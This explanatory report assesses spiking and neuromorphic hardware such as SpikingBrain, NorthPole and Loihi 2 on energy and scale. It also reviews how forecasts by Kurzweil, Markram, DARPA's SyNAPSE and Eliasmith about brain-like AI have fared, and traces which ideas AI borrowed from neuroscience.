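Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, worked with much larger models. They converted Qwen2.5-7B, an existing transformer with 7 billion parameters, into two new models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. This took further training on about 150 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of what training from scratch would need. They used hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX.

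On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smaller model scored 65.8 per cent, compared with 74.2 for the original. The larger model scored 73.6, still slightly below the 7-billion-parameter model it came from. These scores are for versions that use ordinary numbers. Replacing the numbers with spikes lowered performance by roughly another 2 per cent.

SpikingBrain became known for answering long prompts over 100 times faster, but that figure is an extrapolation to a prompt of 4 million tokens. At 1 million tokens, Pan and colleagues measured a 26.5-fold speedup in the time to the first word, on Nvidia H100 chips. The gain came from replacing the transformer's comparison of every word with every other word, rather than from spikes. The replacement method uses an amount of computation that grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

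The energy saving is also a calculation. On average, each value becomes 1.13 spikes, and each spike triggers an addition that uses about 0.03 picojoules. The total is 0.034 picojoules, compared with 1.5 for a 16-bit multiplication and addition or 0.23 for an 8-bit one, which gives savings of about 43-fold and 7-fold. But this counts only the arithmetic. A chip also has to fetch the connection strengths from memory, and it can skip this only for inputs that send no spikes, which were 18.4 per cent of the total. Since fetching data usually takes more energy than arithmetic, the real saving would be much smaller. Pan and colleagues describe the hardware assumptions as idealised.

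Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a successor, *SpikingBrain2.0*, by converting a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They used under 7,000 GPU-hours to produce a text model and a second model that also handles images. The text model kept about 95 per cent of the original's average score on general tests but did much worse on hard reasoning. The best version solved 47 per cent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 77 per cent for Qwen's own reasoning model. SpikingBrain2.0 is faster than Qwen on very long texts, but with a prompt of 128,000 tokens it takes 9 milliseconds to write each new token, compared with 6 for Qwen.

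This time the team also designed a circuit for the spiking version and simulated it. The circuit drew 317 milliwatts, 46.5 per cent less than the 593 drawn by a standard 8-bit design at the same clock speed. This saving is much smaller than the sevenfold estimate for the earlier model, but the result is more careful. The simulation covered only one circuit that multiplies grids of numbers, without the memory and connections of a full computer. The lower power also saves energy only if the circuit finishes the work in about the same time as the standard design.

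### NorthPole keeps the memory and drops the spikes

IBM's TrueNorth was a spiking chip, but its successor, NorthPole, does ordinary arithmetic with 2-, 4- or 8-bit numbers. Its main brain-inspired feature is that memory sits beside processing. In 2023 IBM reported that NorthPole could recognise 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with similar technology. The network in that test had only about 25 million connection strengths, which fit easily on one chip.

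Language models are harder to fit on NorthPole chips. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that draws 30 kilowatts. It runs three copies of an IBM model with 8 billion parameters, and each user gets a new token every 2.8 milliseconds, which is very fast. But a NorthPole chip has only 224 megabytes of memory, so each copy takes 84 cards, while a single H100 can hold the whole model. A model with 120 billion parameters would need 440 cards in two racks.

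NorthPole uses less energy per token than Loihi 2, even with a larger model. Sixteen NorthPole cards running a model with 3 billion parameters produce 28,356 tokens a second and draw 672 watts, or about 24 millijoules per token. Loihi 2 needed 405 millijoules per token for a model an eighth of the size. The comparison is rough, because the NorthPole figure covers a batch of users and leaves out the power used by the server that holds the cards. It still suggests that keeping memory close to the processor and using low-precision numbers can save a lot of energy without spikes.

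### How the saving shrinks as activity rises

Many reports of large savings compare a spiking network with an ordinary one that nobody has tried to make efficient. *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (2023) raised this problem. For a fairer comparison, Yan and colleagues paired each spiking network with an ordinary network that has the same connections and represents about the same number of different values. They then modelled the energy each would use on typical neuromorphic hardware, including the energy needed to move data.

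Suppose a neuron has N inputs, the network runs for T steps, and each input fires in a fraction s of those steps. Its energy use is roughly

energy ≈ N × T × s × (cost of sending a spike + cost of fetching a strength + cost of one addition)

The ordinary network processes its inputs once, so the resources it uses don't depend on s. With 4,096 inputs, five steps and 4-bit connection strengths, the break-even spike rate in the model is 5.7 per cent. The other values in this table scale in proportion.

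| Spike rate | Spikes arriving in five steps | Energy compared with the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 205 | 18% |
| 2% | 410 | 35% |
| 4% | 819 | 70% |
| 5.7% | 1,167 | 100% |
| 10% | 2,048 | 175% |

The spiking network uses less than a fifth of the energy of a comparable non-spiking network when its spike rate is 1 per cent, but more energy when the rate is 10 per cent. Yan and colleagues treat a 10 per cent rate over four time steps as typical of well-known spiking networks.

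Running a spiking network for more steps makes it more accurate but also uses more energy. In the image test, the three-step version had a spike rate of 5.5 per cent and used 1.3 per cent less energy than its ordinary counterpart. The seven-step version had a spike rate of 8.2 per cent and used 2.2 times as much energy as its counterpart. So the only version that saved energy was eleven percentage points less accurate. These results come from a model of the hardware, and a chip designed differently could do better.

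In a brain, the rate is only about 0.1 per cent for one-millisecond steps, compared with 35.7 per cent in SpikingBrain2.0. SpikingBrain2.0 encodes numbers differently, so the 5.7 per cent limit doesn't apply to it directly, but its activity is still far less sparse than a brain's. The case for neuromorphic hardware would be much stronger if someone could train a capable language model to work with brain-like sparsity.

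### Why batches favour graphics processors

A GPU keeps most of a language model in separate memory chips. Fetching 64 bits from such memory takes about 1,300 picojoules, according to Yan and colleagues, or roughly 160 for a one-byte connection strength. Multiplying and adding then take only about 0.23 picojoules, so with one user, nearly all the energy goes to fetching. If the GPU serves 64 users together, it can fetch each strength once and use it 64 times, which reduces the fetching energy per strength to about 2.5 picojoules for each user.

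The effect can change the energy used per token by a factor of more than 10,000. Running the same small language model, the H100 used 9,800 millijoules per token when it wrote tokens one at a time and 0.9 millijoules per token when it read many at once.

A neuromorphic chip already stores its connection strengths beside the processor, so it gains much less from batching. In Yan and colleagues' model, a typical spiking network with batches of 64 beats its non-spiking equivalent only if spikes travel an average of less than 0.05 links between cores. The two published layouts they cite average 0.64 and 1.5 links.

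Testing hardware with one user at a time is fair for a robot or a hearing aid, which can't wait for other people's requests to fill a batch, but not for a data centre, which serves many users at once. A company trying to build human-level AI would also have to train the model, which means processing enormous batches, and all the language models discussed here were trained on GPUs.

### The dispute over whether the hardware matters

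Dhireesha Kudithipudi and colleagues argued for larger machines in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a 2025 review in *Nature*. They think the field is at a critical point and set out what big systems would need, including sparse connections and shared software tools. In many of the uses they consider, size, weight and power are limited.

Dylan Muir and Sadique Sheik, both then at the neuromorphic chip company SynSense, published *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies* in *Nature Communications* the same year. They argue that surrogate gradients have largely solved the problem of programming spiking networks, and that digital designs have made the chips easier to deploy. They expect the chips to be used in battery-powered devices, household sensors and wearables. This is plausible, and the results for spoken commands support it. But neither paper shows that neuromorphic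 hardware will lead to human-level AI, and the chips could sell in the millions for products like earphones without making human-level AI any more likely.

Steven Byrnes sees no sign that neuromorphic hardware will matter for human-level AI. He wants to use the brain's way of learning, and a learning method can run on any computer with enough speed and memory. The language-model results so far give him little reason to change his mind.

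Supporters can reply that the contest has not been fair. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the machines people already have, even if another idea is better. Neural networks were once held back by the available hardware. In 2012 a team at Google used 1,000 machines with ordinary processors to train a network of a billion connections. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained one of that size on three machines with GPUs. Nvidia had developed those chips mainly for video games, so Muir and Sheik's smaller markets could in principle pay for better neuromorphic chips in the same way.

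The lottery may explain why nobody has found a spiking method that beats transformers, but it isn't evidence that one exists. SpikingBrain also suggests that the barrier is now lower. If a small team can convert an existing model in a few thousand GPU-hours, a company with a much better neuromorphic chip wouldn't have to wait for researchers to start from scratch.

Electricity demand is a better reason to expect change. DeBole and colleagues cite projections that AI data centres will use a double-digit percentage of the world's electricity by 2030. That looks too high, since the International Energy Agency's 2025 forecast for all data centres was just under 3 per cent. But local supply can run short long before global supply does, and a single site may need a gigawatt.

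Savings on electricity alone would not make companies switch to neuromorphic chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it constantly for five years costs about $2,500, less than a tenth of the $26,000 that buyers paid for it in 2025. Cooling and other equipment add to the bill, but the chip still costs more. Efficiency matters much more where a company can afford more chips but can't get the power to run them. There, a chip that did the same work with half the energy would double the site's output. That chip might well be something like NorthPole or a more efficient GPU, neither of which needs spikes.

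### What the hardware would have to show

To count as a step toward human-level AI, a neuromorphic computer would have to run a model close to the best available, on real chips, without significant loss of accuracy. A fair comparison would be with a current GPU running a well-optimised model and serving as many users as it can handle efficiently. Researchers would have to measure the energy used by both complete systems, including memory and the links between chips. Any advantage would also have to hold as the model grew, and the advantage estimated for a single Loihi 2 chip did not.

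Even then, cheaper operation would only make an existing kind of AI more widely available. The hardware would matter more if it allowed a kind of training that is too expensive on GPUs. The most convincing example would be a machine that kept learning from its own experience, with brain-like sparsity and without forgetting what it knew. Neuromorphic chips can already change their connections as they run, but nobody has used this to train a system that rivals a modern language model.

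## How have the forecasts by Kurzweil and by builders of brain-like machines fared?

Kurzweil says 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 were right. Independent graders put the share between 30 and 42 per cent, and judged 24 per cent of his predictions for 2019 to be right. His best-known forecast, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, may still come true, but without the knowledge of the brain he thought it would need. Builders of brain-like machines have been fairly good at predicting how many artificial neurons their machines would hold, and much worse at predicting what the machines could do.

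### How Kurzweil scored himself

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded them himself.

| Grade | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partly correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

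The figure of 86 per cent combines the top two rows. Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but he expected it to within a year or two. He thought this was fair because the book gave dates by decade and his critics had said he was wrong by decades or centuries. Yet he told Fortune (2017) that 78 per cent had been right "exactly to the year". He also named a prediction that had failed, self-driving cars by 2009.

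Some of the top grades Kurzweil gave his predictions depend on a generous reading. He predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and marked this correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. He also predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and his evidence included phones in people's pockets and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He marked his prediction of "at least a dozen computers" on and around the body as essentially correct, partly because one processor can have several cores.

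The total also depends on how finely the assessor divides the text. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier self-assessment of the same book, in which Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 per cent together.

### What independent graders found

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, counted 172 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers rated them true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Only one volunteer graded all 172, but giving each grader equal weight hardly changed the result. A separate group graded the predictions through Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points for useful tasks, and gave harsher ratings.

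Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions. He divided them into 105 statements and asked volunteers to judge the world as it was in 2019. Thirty-four people replied, 24 of whom graded every statement, and together they made 3,078 judgements. The table adds up the results, using the 2019 percentages in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

| | 2009, nine volunteers | 2009, Youtopia | 2019, 34 volunteers |
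|---|---|---|---|
| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| Cannot decide | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 57% | 67% |

In the 2019 exercise, "false" alone accounted for 52 per cent. The graders agreed unanimously on five statements, all of them false and all about virtual reality or touch at a distance. One was that people would often prefer to meet through a simulation, even for sex, when the other person was nearby. The graders rated the statement that a human underclass would still exist as the most accurate. They also rated highly the prediction that privacy would remain a major issue despite nearly unbreakable encryption, which was less obvious in 1999.

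These percentages are rough. Graders had to decide what "common" or "typical" meant, and some may not have known about recent products. Many of the statements also depended on each other. For example, Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, then added that most local roads would still be conventional. One grader marked the first statement false and the second true, although the second was hardly a prediction. The audits also had no list of predictions by another forecaster from 1999 to compare with his.

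Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was much better than chance, because the predictions were specific and most things a person might predict do not happen. He called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". That seems fair, and it means the 86 per cent figure is not a good reason to trust the dates of 2029 and 2045.

A commenter on Armstrong's first audit noticed that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology, and did much better on software. His route to human-level AI relies on all three. Some readers of the audits suggested that he was right about what would happen but about ten years early. This fits some cases, such as translation apps and reliable speech recognition, but a fixed delay would not produce the pattern the commenter noticed.

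### The dates for understanding the brain

In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 it would be "fully recognized" that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own pattern of connections. This prediction got more "cannot decide" grades than any other, probably because anatomists had long known most of it. He also predicted significant progress in reverse-engineering the brain from scans, a prediction so vague that almost any outcome would satisfy it.

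In his 2005 book, Kurzweil set a harder target of understanding the brain's principles of operation in the 2020s. The decade has just over three years left. His argument requires enough knowledge to build a machine that thinks as people do, and by that standard the prediction is very likely to fail.

Kurzweil's date for effective software models of human intelligence, the mid-2020s, is harder to judge. By 2025, language models could write essays and computer programs, answer examination questions and converse on almost any subject. Judged only by what programs can do, he was arguably about on time. If the method also counts, he was wrong, because in 2005 he expected the models to come from reverse-engineering the brain, whereas the successful programs came from training large artificial neural networks on text.

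This mixed result also weakens the case for his method. Kurzweil derived the date from trends in computing power and brain scanning. Computing power per dollar and scanner resolution both improved more slowly than he expected, yet capable software arrived at about the right time. The forecast's success is therefore weak evidence that these trends can predict other dates.

### The bet with Mitch Kapor

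According to History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, Kurzweil expected in 1990 that a computer would pass the Turing test around 2020, and by 2005 he had moved the date to 2029. He had already bet on the later date in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), in which Kapor predicts that no machine will have passed by 2029 and Kurzweil predicts that one will. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation runs the bet.

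The two men published their terms as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). One trial works like this:

1. Three human judges each interview four candidates by text. One candidate is the computer and the other three are people trying to show that they are human.

2. Each interview lasts two hours, so each judge spends eight hours on the trial and the three judges spend 24 between them.

3. Each judge says whether each candidate is human, and ranks the four from least to most human.

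4. The computer passes if it convinces at least two judges that it is human and its median rank is at least as high as those of two of the three people.

The last condition means the computer must seem about as human as most of the real people, as well as plausible on its own. A session has at least three such trials.

### Why a 2025 result doesn't settle it

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a shorter test on two groups, students and paid online participants. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. If interrogators could not tell the two apart, they would choose the program half the time.

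| Program | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to act like a particular kind of person | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did. LLaMa's score did not differ significantly from 50 per cent. Jones and Bergen planned their analysis in advance and assigned participants at random, so this is good evidence that a language model can pass as a person in a short conversation.

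The bet sets a much harder test. Each interview lasts two hours, 24 times as long, and the judge can concentrate on one candidate. That leaves time to return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate an invented game, or ask for a detailed story about its childhood and check it for contradictions. The instructions also mattered a great deal. They told the program to act like a young person who writes briefly and uses slang, and short replies give an interrogator little to work with in five minutes. Without this persona, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36 per cent.

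ELIZA's score shows how lenient the short test is. The program dates from the 1960s and mostly turns the user's statements into questions, yet nearly a quarter of interrogators chose it over a real person. It did about as well as GPT-4o, which is far more capable but was given no persona.

Kurzweil has been strict about what counts as passing the Turing test. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, fooled a third of the judges in five-minute conversations at an event in London. Its promoters announced that it had passed the test. Kurzweil didn't claim his winnings, and he published a conversation in which the program performed badly. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of doubtful claims before a real pass.

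The bet is still open, and forecasters favour Kurzweil. Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and they have since raised the chance to 85 per cent. On a related question, their median estimate for when an AI will pass a long, adversarial Turing test is May 2029, a few months before the deadline. Traders in a smaller market, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, have put his chances at 60 per cent. That market pays out only if the Long Now Foundation declares him the winner, so someone also has to organise the trial in time.

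If no program passes the Turing test by 2029, that might be only weak evidence about machine intelligence. Companies usually train their models to admit that they are machines. To build a program that passes, a developer would have to train it to pose as a human and hide its speed and much of its knowledge, because a program that can translate Latin and debug software within seconds is obviously not an ordinary person.

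Kurzweil has said that even if a machine first passed the Turing test in 2033, his view of the future would be essentially correct. That is reasonable in his dispute with Kapor, who doubted that a machine would pass anywhere near that soon. But Kurzweil presents his dates as the result of a method for predicting when technologies will arrive, and a missed date should count against such a method.

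### Markram's simulated human brain

In July 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told a TED conference in Oxford that his team could build a human brain in a computer in ten years. He had started the Blue Brain Project in 2005. By the time of the talk it had simulated a column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons.

Armstrong and Sotala would call this a plan, their term for a prediction that a particular project will succeed if someone decides to carry it out. A plan can fail because nobody pays for it, but Markram got much of the funding he asked for. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion, and it eventually spent around €600 million.

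In 2015 the Blue Brain team published its reconstruction of a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Before the project ended in 2024, the team built a larger rat model, which covered several connected areas and had 4.2 million neurons. Other researchers can use the models to study how cells of different shapes affect a circuit, but a human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons as the larger model.

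In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's narrow aims and its management, and Markram lost control of the project the following year. Its new leaders concentrated on tools for other researchers. By the time it ended in 2023, the project had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and a shared computing platform called EBRAINS, and had paid for much of the development of the SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS neuromorphic machines. One of its groups modelled the brains of individual epilepsy patients to help surgeons find where seizures begin. These models describe the average activity of whole brain regions, and the project never simulated a human brain at the level of its cells.

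Lack of computing power doesn't explain this. Researchers had projected that a model of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons, would need a computer capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and half a gigawatt of electricity. In 2022 the American supercomputer Frontier passed that speed on about 21 megawatts, less than a twentieth of the projected power. Judging by the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, a model with detailed cells would need a faster machine. But even with such a machine, researchers would have lacked the measurements of human cells and connections needed to build the model.

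Markram's forecast also assumed that intelligent behaviour would emerge from a model with enough biological detail. Neither project got far enough to test this assumption.

### SyNAPSE and its ten billion neurons

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started the SyNAPSE programme in 2008 to build neuromorphic hardware that could scale to the size of an animal's brain. Its milestones included a single chip with about a million neurons, then a multi-chip system with about 100 million that was to control a robot as capable as a cat. IBM, the main contractor, aimed in the longer term to build a machine with ten billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would use one kilowatt and fit into two litres.

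IBM reached the first of these in 2014 with the TrueNorth chip. Its largest TrueNorth system had 64 chips and so 64 million neurons. Intel's Pohoiki Springs, built outside the programme, reached 100 million in 2020. Neither effort produced a robot with the abilities of a cat.

TrueNorth's own figures show which part of IBM's larger goal was difficult. Each chip has a million neurons and 256 million synapses and draws 0.07 watts:

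10¹⁰ neurons ÷ 10⁶ per chip = 10,000 chips, or 700 watts

10¹⁴ synapses ÷ (2.56 × 10⁸) per chip ≈ 390,000 chips, or 27 kilowatts

The design was already within the power limit when scaled by number of neurons, but it needed 27 times too much power when scaled by number of synapses, and that figure excludes the links between chips. The SpiNNaker2 machine in Dresden now comes closest to the goal. It has capacity for five to ten billion neurons and perhaps a tenth of the target number of synapses, but it uses roughly fourteen times the power limit and its cabinets fill a room.

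SyNAPSE's chip milestone was a good forecast because engineers controlled nearly everything it depended on. They could decide how simple to make a neuron and calculate how many would fit on the chip. The cat-like robot, by contrast, needed a program that nobody knew how to write.

### Eliasmith's fifty years

Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist and philosopher at the University of Waterloo, made the most careful of the builders' forecasts. He led the team that built Spaun, a model of 2.5 million spiking neurons that can recognise handwritten digits, remember lists and write its answers with a simulated arm. In *On the Eve of Artificial Minds*, Eliasmith (2015) predicted machines with human-level intelligence and physical ability in about fifty years (around 2065).

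His timeline predicts how many neurons ordinary and neuromorphic computers will be able to simulate in real time, and what behaviour he expects at each stage. He assumes that these numbers double every eighteen months, or grow about tenfold every five years. He counts all the neurons in a system, but includes only systems that run fast enough to interact with the real world.

He expected neuromorphic projects to reach millions and then billions of neurons within three or four years. SpiNNaker had room for about a billion by late 2018, so he was nearly right. Whether growth has kept up with his rate depends on the starting year. The largest neuromorphic systems had about a million neurons in 2014. At his rate, they would reach about 160 million by 2025, and Darwin Monkey has room for over two billion. But starting from SpiNNaker's billion in 2018, they would reach about 25 billion by 2025,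 and the largest machine has room for only five to ten billion.

The models have grown more slowly than the machines. GESDA's *Artificial Cognition* describes a 2018 version of Spaun with about six million neurons and 20 billion connections, which could also follow instructions and solve parts of a test of fluid intelligence. Spaun had 2.5 million neurons in 2012, so growing tenfold every five years would have given it about 40 million by 2018. The team may not have needed that many. But Eliasmith had written that theory was ahead of the available computers, and that neuromorphic hardware should soon remove that constraint. By 2025 the largest machines could hold over 300 times as many neurons as his model used.

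He was too optimistic about some of the companies he listed. Qualcomm, for example, had demonstrated a learning robot with a simulated version of its planned Zeroth chip, but it never sold the chip and later used the name for software on its ordinary phone processors. He also expected ordinary computers to hit a power barrier, which would make neuromorphic hardware the usual basis for artificial minds. It is too early to judge that prediction, though the data centres behind today's AI still use conventional chips.

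Eliasmith called solving difficult algorithmic and integration problems "perhaps the most fragile aspect" of his prediction, and he mentioned slow progress in robotic muscles and touch sensors. He also thought critics were "probably correct" that large amounts of data would not be enough. Language models have since gone much further by relying on large amounts of data than he expected, although they have not yet matched everything people can do.

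### When could a machine have 86 billion neurons?

Eliasmith's growth rate gives a date for a machine with as many neurons as a person. Start with the two billion in Darwin Monkey in 2025, and let t be the year:

N(t) = 2 × 10⁹ × 10^((t − 2025)/5)

The human brain has 43 times as many neurons, and the base-10 logarithm of 43 is about 1.63. Multiplying that by five gives a little over eight years, so N reaches 86 billion in 2033. The date depends on which machine is used and what is counted.

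| Starting point in 2025 | Target | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion neurons, Darwin Monkey | 86 billion neurons | 2033 |
| 5 billion neurons, SpiNNaker2 machine | 86 billion neurons | 2031 |
| 100 billion synapses, Darwin Monkey | 10¹⁴ synapses | 2040 |
| 100 billion synapses, Darwin Monkey | 10¹⁵ synapses | 2045 |

The match between the last row and Kurzweil's date for the Singularity is a coincidence. Slower growth would also make every date later. Capacity rose from SpiNNaker's one billion neurons in 2018 to its successor's five billion in 2025, which is a tenfold rise every ten years. At that rate, capacity would reach 86 billion neurons in 2037.

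These years refer only to when a machine could reach that size, because there would still be no program to make its neurons think. A government could have a machine that large much sooner by ordering about seventeen copies of the Dresden system, so the date depends mostly on whether anyone wants to pay for it.

Eliasmith mentions that IBM tested the TrueNorth design in simulations of up to 500 billion neurons, almost six times as many as a person has. The largest ran on a supercomputer about 1,500 times slower than real time. It tested a chip's architecture and did nothing intelligent, which suggests that a large number of neurons isn't enough to produce even a slow mind. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, most of them in the cerebellum.

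Eliasmith's own forecast implies that a machine needs more than a human brain's worth of neurons to reach human-level intelligence. He expected a billion neurons by about 2018, and at his growth rate the number would reach 86 billion, roughly that of a human brain, in 2028. That is nearly forty years before his date for human-level machines, so most of the fifty years in his forecast are for working out how to use the neurons.

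### Where the forecasts agree and differ

The table sets the four forecasts side by side.

| Forecast | What it extrapolates | What it assumes about software | Date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Price-performance of computing, resolution of brain scans | Brain research will supply the methods | 2029 | Hardware late, brain methods missing, conversation roughly on time |
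| SyNAPSE, 2008 | Neurons and synapses per chip and per watt | Researchers will find programs that suit the chips | Mid-2010s | Chip on time, no cat-like robot |
| Markram, 2009 | Speed of supercomputers, amount of biological data | Behaviour will emerge from enough detail | 2019 | Parts of a rat's cortex |
| Eliasmith, 2015 | Neurons simulated in real time | Existing theories of the brain can be combined and scaled up | About 2065 | Billion-neuron machine nearly on time, models far behind |

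All four expected computing hardware to improve exponentially and the brain to provide most of what the software needed. They were broadly right about hardware, though Kurzweil was too optimistic about price. But no project has yet turned knowledge of the brain into a machine with general intelligence.

Eliasmith's forecast of 2065 is much later than Kurzweil's 2029 mainly because Eliasmith allowed far more time to solve the problems of control, learning and integration. Their hardware assumptions were similar, since Eliasmith's doubling time of eighteen months is close to the sixteen months in Kurzweil's 2024 book. Eliasmith may have been more cautious because he had spent years trying to make a simulated brain do eight simple tasks. But Markram also had plenty of experience building such models, and he still allowed only ten years for a whole human brain. He was also seeking money for a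 very large project, which is easier to get if the promised result is ten years away rather than fifty.

Builders now tend to have narrower aims. Kudithipudi and colleagues, who include leading designers of both SpiNNaker machines, describe neuromorphic computing as a way to run artificial neural networks efficiently. Engineers can test such a claim within a few years.

### What surveys and market forecasts add

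Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers in 2012 and 2013 which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. The 170 people who answered could choose more than one. About 48 per cent chose cognitive science, 40 per cent artificial neural networks, 37 per cent faster hardware and 29 per cent whole brain emulation. A third chose methods that were still unknown.

The figure for emulation combines groups that disagreed sharply. Among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46 per cent chose it, but none of the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers did. That group is small, and expertise in AI doesn't make someone an expert on brain scanning. Still, nothing in AI's progress since then suggests they were wrong to leave out copying a brain.

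In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level AI. A researcher can think that language models lack something important without thinking that spikes or a connectome would provide it, though supporters of brain-like computing sometimes take such doubts as encouragement.

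Forecasts of the market for neuromorphic chips are much weaker evidence. Neural Arc Research (2026) puts the market at $4.99 billion in 2023 and forecasts $20.86 billion in 2030, a growth rate of 22.7 per cent a year. MarketsandMarkets, a company that sells such forecasts, put it at $28.5 million in 2024. These estimates of the existing market differ by a factor of about 175, presumably because the two companies count different products. BrainChip, one of the few listed companies that specialise in neuromorphic chips, had revenue of less than half a million dollars in 2024.

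Even an accurate sales forecast would say little about human-level AI, since the likeliest products are small battery-powered devices.

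## Did AI reach its present ability by imitating the brain?

Imitating the brain accounts for only a small part of AI's present ability. AI researchers borrowed a few general ideas from neuroscience, nearly all of them before 2000, and made most of their later progress by training larger networks on more data. The detailed models of brain regions that Kurzweil expected in 2005 contributed almost nothing to today's language models. He was largely wrong about how researchers would develop human-level AI, though his predicted date may still prove right.

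### The planned route and the actual one

In 2005, Kurzweil proposed scanning the brain, modeling its regions and running improved versions of the models on faster hardware. He compared earlier AI with aviation, whose engineers had not copied the anatomy of birds.

| | Kurzweil's route in 2005 | What AI developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the design | Models of several hundred brain regions | One general network design, repeated in many layers |
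| Main data | Brain scans and recordings | Text, images and computer code |
| Where abilities come from | Methods that researchers find in each region | Training that adjusts billions of connection strengths |
| When people understand the method | Before they build the machine | Afterwards, and only in part |

The 2005 book also covers most of the second column, but gives it a smaller role. Kurzweil's own company's speech recogniser had learned the patterns of English from thousands of hours of transcribed speech, without rules from linguists. He wrote that the hardest part of building a neural network was supplying its lessons, and he expected future machines to learn on their own from the knowledge people were putting online. He also described a translation program by the computer scientist Franz Josef Och that learned from millions of words of translated text. Kurzweil regarded such methods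 as a toolkit for narrow tasks and expected brain research to greatly enrich it, but they turned out to be the main route to AI's present ability.

### What AI borrowed

The oldest idea AI borrowed from the brain is the artificial neuron with a threshold, which the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described in 1943. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a network of such units that learned to recognise printed letters.

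The perceptron had only one layer of adjustable connections, which limited what it could learn. Suppose a unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and should fire when exactly one of them is on. It fires when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

To stay off when both inputs are off, a single unit needs a threshold θ of at least zero. To fire for either input alone, it needs weights w₁ and w₂ that are each greater than θ. But then their sum is also greater than θ, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third fires only if the first does and the second doesn't.

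Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits of this kind in a 1969 book, and most funding for neural networks disappeared. Kurzweil visited Rosenblatt in 1964 and recalls him saying that more layers would overcome the perceptron's weaknesses. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without testing the idea.

Computer vision borrowed more of the brain's structure. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at a particular angle in one place, while others responded to the same angle anywhere in a small area. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers modelled on these two types of cell. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a similar design to read handwritten postal codes in 1989. In 2012 a much larger version, trained on 1.2 million photographs with two GPUs, won an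 image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 for the runner-up. Even these networks depart from biology, because they apply the same connection strengths at every point in the image, and a brain has no known way to keep distant synapses identical.

Reward learning has a more tangled history. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two computer scientists who drew on studies of animal conditioning, developed a method that learns from errors in prediction:

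δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the future reward the program predicts from a situation, r is the reward it has just received, and γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. If the program predicts 0.4, receives 1 and predicts no further reward, δ is 0.6, and the program raises its estimate for that situation. Psychology inspired this algorithm, which later helped to explain the brain. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz found that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ, firing more when juice arrives unexpectedly and less when expected juice fails to arrive.

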